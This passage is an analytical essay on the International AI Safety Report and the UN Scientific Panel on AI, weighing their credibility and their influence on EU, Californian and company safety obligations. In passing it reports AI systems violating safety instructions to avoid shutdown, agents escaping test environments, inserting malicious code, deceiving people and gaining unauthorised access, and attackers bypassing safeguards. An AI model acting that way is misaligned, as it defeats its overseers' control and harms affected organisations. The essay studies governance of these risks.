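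The 2024 interim report had a section on the global AI divide. The 2026 contents list has no such section, although the text notes that probably fewer than a tenth of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The team concentrated on risks from the newest systems, which made the report more useful to officials who regulate those systems but less useful to many others. A health ministry in East Africa may have more immediate use for the UN AI Panel's example of a system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" when translating into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

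The UN AI Panel is also more representative. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the AI Safety Report are African. The Group of 77 defended the panel's appointments. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

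But members do not always work in their own countries. Hoda Heidari sits on the panel as an Iranian, but the 2024 interim report listed her as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. That does not make her expertise less valuable, but her membership might not satisfy an official who complains that nobody studied the problem from inside his country. The panel's money also comes from elsewhere. Its listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. Fudan University notes that institutions meant to serve the Global South still depend on rich countries and a few foundations.

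Many governments cannot check either report, which is the main difficulty for credibility. The UN Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They have to rely on indirect signs of credibility, as Cash and colleagues would predict, and it is reassuring to see members from their own region on a panel. Developing countries therefore probably find both reports credible enough and the UN AI Panel more legitimate and more salient, though this is an inference.

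### Frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models have shown their attitude to the reports more by taking part than by commenting on fairness. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 AI Safety Report. Elon Musk's xAI did not, and neither did any developer from mainland China. Companies that spent staff time on a draft presumably found it relevant and thought their comments might be heard. They had more reason to read it to learn what regulators would soon be reading than to learn about their own models.

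Much of the report's evidence also comes from these companies. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s November update on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used developers' figures to report that attackers who had ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time. A company can hardly call a finding based on its own figures unscientific, but it can choose which tests to publish.

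The UN AI Panel is probably harder for developers to accept. Its mandate extends to jobs, children's mental health and the concentration of power, where companies face more accusations and have less of a technical advantage over their critics. In its first brief, the panel examined an embarrassing failure at OpenAI and concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Four members work at large American technology firms, which may make the panel more credible inside the industry but makes it less credible to some people outside it.

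### Evidence that ages quickly

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN AI Panel later cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If T is the doubling time in months, the length grows over m months by a factor of

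2^(m/T)

Over the 12 months between annual reports, that means growth by a factor of 3.3 if T is seven months and 8 if T is four. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, the slower rate would give a factor of more than 1,200. Extrapolating the trend that far is unreliable, but the pace of growth explains why neither AI body copied the IPCC's timetable.

Some findings change in kind, as well as in degree, within months. The UN AI Panel's July report described AI systems that violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. By September the panel was examining a break-in at a real company. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together outside the laboratory. A government that relied on the July report in October would have missed some of the most important evidence.

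The panel produces its thematic briefs quickly, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, they receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The September brief was an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when leaders were in New York. The panel's most salient output is therefore also among its least thoroughly checked. One serious error in a brief could damage the standing of the annual report, since few readers will remember that the two go through different procedures.

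Outside experts also depend on companies for information about recent systems. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. A panel that doubts a company's account of an unreleased model may have nothing to compare it with, however impartial its members are, whereas a climate scientist who doubts a temperature record can check other thermometers.

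### Disagreement about extreme risks

Experts disagree most about the dangers that would justify the costliest rules. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Yann LeCun, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but LeCun has dismissed the idea. The 2024 interim report says that its contributors disagreed on questions "minor and major". It attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and whether those measures would work.

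That account of the dispute is useful because it separates questions that tests of today's models can inform from guesses about politics. Experts may agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether companies will install adequate safeguards. The team drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2026 edition to give readers a more specific range of outcomes.

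The choice of experts matters more when they disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the experts in a field put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and the other half at 20 per cent. A panel of 40 that reflected the field would have an average estimate of 10.5 per cent. With 28 members from the more worried group, the average would be 14.3 per cent, and with 12 it would be 6.7 per cent. The choice of members could therefore more than double the estimate, even if every member were honest and well qualified. A written summary can be skewed in the same way, and readers are less likely to notice.

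Reporting the whole range of views is fair to the minority and gives people who expect little danger more reason to trust the panel. It also makes the finding less useful to negotiators, as the threshold games suggest. In its September brief, the UN AI Panel did not predict a severe loss of control but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. Governments can agree with that and still disagree completely about how much to spend on prevention.

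### Company employees and a shared chair

Almost every government in the UN talks wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Oweke doubts that this is possible when a tenth of the members work mainly for large American companies. That count leaves out industry ties elsewhere, such as those of Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory.

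The ozone treaty's technology panel had far more industry experts than this one and benefited from them, but their companies had conflicting interests and many needed the panel to succeed. AI companies also compete fiercely, but they may share an interest in having a panel play down the need for limits on all of them. Some developers would answer that rules they could accept are better than a disaster. In any case, it should be easy to find out who employs each member, and the panel should explain when a member must stay out of a discussion. As UN experts, the members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but a salary or shareholding might still affect their judgement.

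Financial ties have raised similar suspicions. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties can make the panel seem less legitimate even if no donor has influenced its reports. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues had already argued in July, in an article that Tanner and colleagues cite, that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

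Critics have also looked for bias in the wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" but doesn't mention the people who develop and train them. He thinks this attempt at neutrality is political, because policymakers may copy a definition in which nobody is responsible. But elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and it repeatedly notes how few companies control the technology. His criticism is therefore strongest if lawmakers borrow the definition and ignore the rest of the report.

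Bengio's several roles create a different problem. Besides leading both bodies, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Two days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, he told the Security Council that leading companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions". Many listeners would not have known whether they were hearing a panel's finding or his own opinion.

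There are good reasons for him to hold these positions. Few scientists have his reputation, and any informed chair would have an opinion about the dangers of AI, even if they kept it private. The other members can also outvote or correct him. But a government that wants to reject both AI assessments now has to discredit only him. Sherwood Rowland's campaign against CFCs also helped the ozone negotiations, but he did not chair the panel that assessed the evidence.

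Besides Bengio, at least four other members of the UN AI Panel have served the AI Safety Report as writers or advisers, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the report's advisory panel in 2024. The UN report also cites the 2026 AI Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", the idea that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw growing agreement about AI risks, partly because of the two reports. That agreement is real, but given this overlap, the UN report is not a fully independent check on the AI Safety Report.

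### Should governments approve the findings?

In the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted a light link that would let governments guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Council on Foreign Relations article does not suggest that developing countries demanded IPCC-style line-by-line approval, though their argument could be extended to support it. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries but takes both concerns seriously, warning that too much government involvement can damage credibility and that complete isolation can make findings irrelevant.

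Approving a report might give governments a sense of ownership, as supporters of the IPCC's procedure argue. Governments also know things experts may miss, such as which questions their regulators have to answer and what a term means in their law. If an AI treaty ever comes to a vote, negotiators could start from sentences all sides had already accepted. These benefits matter most to countries that build no frontier models and have few other ways to influence the discussion.

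Independence protects findings that powerful governments would like to soften. The UN AI Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Under a consensus rule, either country could block a sentence about its own companies. Accurate but unwelcome information can be lost this way, as charts were from the climate summary in Berlin. At Geneva the European Union argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Government approval would also take time that an AI panel does not have, as the IPCC's long dispute over its timetable suggests.

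The influence of the United States and China is also an argument for having governments approve the summary. Any serious rule on frontier AI needs both countries' consent, so even a weak summary they had approved might be more useful than a frank one they could ignore. But the United States approved the 1.5°C report without endorsing it, and if approval creates so little commitment, it is a poor reason to accept a slower and vaguer report.

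In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in August 2024 before either full report existed, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and co-authors proposed dividing the work. They thought one institution would struggle to be both politically inclusive and scientifically rigorous at the speed AI requires. The UN could lead a broad process involving many governments, while independent scientists continued the report begun at Bletchley and concentrated on the risks of advanced AI.

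Events have roughly followed this plan, except that the UN AI Panel is itself independent of governments. Neither body therefore offers the direct government involvement that was supposed to be the UN's strength. The same scientist leads both, so they are also less separate than a division of labour would suggest.

Researchers could instead run an assessment through their own conferences. NeurIPS and ICML, the largest in machine learning, already recruit thousands of reviewers each year and publish on a fixed schedule. They could elect authors, invite public objections and revise the findings annually without government money or permission. Such a report might be very credible to scientists and developers. American officials could not call it UN overreach, and Chinese researchers already submit work to the same conferences. But company employees write many of the papers, reviewers have more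 practice judging new results than summarising a field, and governments such as Senegal's would have no more say than they have now. A conference-led assessment could more easily check the technical chapters of the official reports than replace them.

A more practical compromise is to let governments choose some of the questions and leave the answers to the experts, much as farmers and water managers do with the aquifer model in Nebraska. The UN AI Panel has the beginnings of such an arrangement, since it hears governments' views in the General Assembly and says it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. If those tasks included questions such as which tests a small country should require before a hospital uses an AI system, governments would gain some stake in the panel's work without a veto over the results. The panel would have to publish the requests and explain any refusals,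 or the countries with the largest missions in New York would set most of the agenda.

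## Have governments and AI companies accepted obligations because of these reports?

Neither the AI Safety Report nor the UN AI Panel's report binds anyone. If they have led governments or companies to accept obligations, they have done so through something else, such as a law, a regulator's code or a company's own policy. The evidence that this has happened comes in four grades:

1. Citation: a rule names the report.
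2. Adoption: a rule contains something that came from the report, such as its list of risks.
3. Testimony: a government or company says that the report changed its position.
4. Cost: a government or company gives something up to comply with a rule that the report helped to bring about.

Every grade of evidence can mislead. Officials may cite a report out of courtesy, two documents may share a list because both copied an older one, and companies like to say that science persuaded them. Even a real cost is weak evidence of a report's influence unless the timing, or what people said at the time, connects it to the report. DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs meets this standard because it came within weeks of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings.

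### Summits and talks

The first full AI Safety Report came out shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists the report and the summit's declaration as separate outcomes, and the two have little in common. The declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), praises the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul but does not name the report. A draft of the declaration that journalists obtained the week before barely mentioned AI's risks, according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

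Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025). The United Kingdom had commissioned the report, and the declaration made no use of it.

The second edition came out less than three weeks before governments adopted a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. This time 86 countries signed, including the United States and China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. The United States signed it weeks after declining to back the report, which suggests that the declaration required little.

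In Geneva in July 2026, the UN AI Panel presented its findings directly to governments. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Later that month, policy specialists met for a private discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. Some participants said the panel's report had helped the UN look beyond building countries' capacity to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting of this kind, although the panel's mandate lasts three years.

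Governments have shown more interest in new institutions since then, but they have tended to cite accidents as the reason. Finland and Norway, joined by 20 other countries, called for an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU backed them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the EU's pursuit of an international agreement by citing AI agents that had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. This is testimony about the EU's reasons, but Virkkunen attributed its effort to the incidents rather than to scientific reports. The UN AI Panel may still have helped officials understand the incidents, since it published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in that September.

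The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, so there is no text to check for a citation of the reports. Military uses of AI are also outside the UN AI Panel's mandate.

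### Laws and codes

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight than any of these declarations. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. Under the Code's own text, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

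The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, never mentions the AI Safety Report, although Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups. In the chapter, companies agree to take account of relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the office endorses, such as a network of government AI safety institutes. The only research report the chapter mentions by name is a RAND study on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy a model.

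Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Safety Report also covers all four, probably because the report and the Code drew on the same earlier discussions rather than because the Code adopted the report's list. The chapter bases its list partly on "international approaches" mentioned in a recital to the AI Act, and that recital already referred to weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim AI Safety Report came out.

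The Code imposes obligations on its signatories. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must normally update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. CSET considers these measures far more demanding than companies' usual practice at the time, although each company still sets its own level of acceptable risk. If the AI Safety Report helped bring about these obligations, they may be its most important effect. But the main evidence that it helped is that the same scientist worked on both documents, which does not reach any of the four grades.

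The clearest example of an expert report shaping a binding law on advanced AI comes from California, which commissioned the report itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on the AI Safety Report to describe the risks. It recommended more openness about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener then amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

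The law's opening findings mention the academics' working group, and its provisions follow much of the advice in the state report. The AI Safety Report has a weaker, indirect claim to have influenced the law. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the law's rules on incident reporting drew on both reports. The state report also had an advantage over the international ones because the governor who would decide whether to sign a bill had asked for it, and its authors were willing to recommend policies.

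SB 53 did not require a large change from the leading companies. According to its findings, developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. By the standard that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, the law is therefore fairly shallow. But it makes such promises harder to abandon, because a large developer can now be fined for failing to follow its published framework.

Evidence from China is weaker. Participants in the same discussion said that Chinese AI law used the AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks), and officials were reportedly using them to track risks. That would mean a government with a large AI industry had adopted the categories. But the speakers were anonymous, and the summary does not name a law. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published four months after the interim AI Safety Report, instead divided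 risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its applications.

The participants also disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought it would take evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Others thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change Chinese attitudes. Neither group seems to have expected an international report to be decisive.

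### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has its own panel of AI experts, and a regulator must respond to the panel's warnings. The Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026. Unlike some members of the UN AI Panel, they cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or one of three associated countries.

The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains the grounds for using it:

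1. The experts must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.
2. More than half of the members must vote for the alert. On a panel of 60 that means 31 votes, and an absent member has the same effect as one who votes no.
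3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It may close the alert, or it may act after informing a board of representatives from the member states.
4. If the office acts, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the company. Three panel members advise it.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which places further duties on its developer. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

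The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. A third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it fears that confidential data would leak. Only the three experts assigned to the task can see what the developer sends.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full powers took effect. But the Commission appointed the panel's experts only ten months into that year.

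The experts' first reported contribution to enforcement followed two incidents that summer, the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office judged the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The panel met Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, says the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It does not mention a qualified alert.

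By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it applies. One possible argument is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

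This is a modest use of the panel's powers, but it differs from anything the international reports have done. Experts helped write questions that a regulator put to two companies, and the companies replied. Unlike a government reading the AI Safety Report, the AI Office has to decide how to respond to an alert.

The panel's experts are independent of AI developers, but they still depend heavily on the Commission, which chooses them, appoints the chair on their recommendation and helps run the secretariat. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The office could therefore close an alert with little explanation if it wanted to avoid a dispute with an important company.

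### What the companies promised

Some of the people running AI companies wanted an international panel before either of the current ones existed. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and six others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety inspired by the IPCC. The six included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a body that would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities, rate of improvement and risks, concentrate on safety and security, and have stable, independent funding.

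The proposed panel would begin as "a purely fact-finding exercise" and avoid acquiring regulatory power. The hope was that governments and companies would both trust it, and that companies would be comfortable giving it detailed information because it would protect their intellectual property. But the published summary did not commit any company to change its behaviour if the panel found serious danger, whereas DuPont had at least said in 1975 what it would do if the evidence went against it.

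The AI Safety Report achieved much of what the proposal described, except that companies do not routinely give its authors detailed private information. One co-author of the proposal, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped lead the working group whose advice shaped California's law. The same ideas can therefore reach lawmakers through people as well as reports, which makes it harder to credit any single document.

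AI companies began publishing their own safety frameworks before the interim version of the AI Safety Report came out. These documents describe the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, but the interim report had come out only days earlier, too late to have done much to persuade them.

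Later versions of developers' frameworks could have used the AI Safety Report, particularly since several developers reviewed its drafts. The EU's Code requires signatories to gather general evidence about each risk by methods such as literature reviews, and the report is an obvious source. However, no frontier developer is known to have set or tightened a limit in its framework because of the report. Citing the report would not prove that it had this effect, because a company can cite it in support of a limit it had already chosen.

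### The limits that company leaders proposed in 2026

In November 2026 the heads of two leading companies called for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments and third-party testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his proposals, governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

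On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to manipulate.

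Four explanations for these proposals are worth comparing:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | The international reports had warned about loss of control and weak safeguards | The warnings began in 2024, long before these proposals |
| The companies' own experience | OpenAI paused training in September after a model gained internet access; Anthropic's research was accelerating | Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay |
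| Expected regulation | The EU had gained new powers, and Democrats had won Congress partly because of voters' concerns about AI | Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, before the election |
| Commercial interest | A law would bind competitors too, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public | Delaying a model can cost a company revenue |

The companies' own experience best explains the timing of their decisions to pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In both cases the relevant information came from inside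 the company, and an international report could not have supplied it.

Expected regulation and competition better explain why the leaders wanted rules for everyone. A company that slows down while its rivals continue faces the problem of a small s in the first section's decision condition. It could want a common rule because it fears an accident, because it wants to avoid falling behind its rivals, or both. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to benefit itself.

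The political timing supports the regulatory explanation. The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, and the EU hoped this would make a global agreement easier (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). DuPont was in a similar position when it began to support a treaty in 1986.

Shared science probably made the proposals easier for others to understand and support, but it is the weakest explanation for them. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic has given up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even if the commercial cost is larger, the delay would not count as the fourth grade of evidence, because no rule required it and nothing links it to an international report.

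### Reviews of a single company

In October 2026, METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

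In its November review, METR used Anthropic's internal data to examine how quickly the company's research was advancing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, but the company had the same data and could have reached its conclusion without METR.

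These reviews are more specific than anything in the AI Safety Report, but Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern may well be justified, but outsiders cannot check it. In the October review, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version had led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

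| | International reports | METR's reviews of Anthropic | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole field | One company's models and practices | A particular model or developer |
| Access to private evidence | Whatever companies choose to share | Granted by Anthropic | The Commission can demand it; the AI Office decides what experts see |
| Control over publication | The authors | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | The panel and AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
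| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, if the panel issues an alert |

To find that a company has broken a rule, a regulator has to know what the rule required and what the company did. Reports on the whole field can help with the first when a rule is vague. The EU's Code, for example, repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods. If the AI Safety Report described a test that researchers widely regarded as necessary, a regulator could cite the report against a company that skipped the test. The International Court of Justice used IPCC reports in much the same way.

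A review like METR's can establish what one company did on a particular day, which a report on the whole field cannot. But a company that fears punishment has good reason to refuse access or redact the worst evidence, so companies might stop inviting METR in if regulators began to fine them based on its findings. Voluntary reviews may therefore work best when nobody intends to use them for enforcement, much as airline pilots report mistakes more freely if they do not expect to be punished.

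The Code deals with part of this problem. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These protections cover tests of models on the market, so they would not have given METR a right to publish Anthropic's internal research data, which now includes some of the most important evidence.

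A regulator that can demand documents is in the strongest position, but it may still need experts to tell it which ones to request, as the EU's panel has begun to do. An open letter to EU leaders, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that this is not enough. According to Uuk's summary, the letter complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

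### Have the reports mattered?

A defender of the reports could reasonably object that much of their influence does not appear in citations or public statements, since it often comes through the people who take part, as Clark and colleagues found. When officials who advised on the AI Safety Report write a procurement rule or question a company, they may use what they learned without citing the report. Its categories have also given people in different countries a common vocabulary. The UN AI Panel has helped put safety on the agenda of the UN, whose members were more interested in access to the technology.

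The reports are also very new. The first full AI Safety Report is less than two years old, whereas the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. If a serious accident or a change of government creates an opportunity for a treaty, negotiators will not have to begin by arguing over what "loss of control" means.

The case against crediting the reports is that every obligation adopted so far has a more convincing explanation. The EU agreed its law before the interim AI Safety Report came out, and Californian lawmakers followed advice that their governor had requested. Companies wrote their first safety frameworks before any report existed, and slowed down in 2026 because of what they had learned from their own models. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has withdrawn its support from the AI Safety Report, and President Trump's executive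 order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

The second argument is stronger on the narrow question of obligations. There is some evidence of adoption in California and perhaps in China, most of it indirect. No government or frontier developer is known to have said that either international report persuaded it to accept a costly rule, and none has been shown to have spent money complying with one for that reason. The defenders are probably right that the reports have changed what officials know and discuss. If officials relied on one of the reports in a decision against a company, that would be the first sign of a more direct effect. The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may provide an early opportunity for such a decision.
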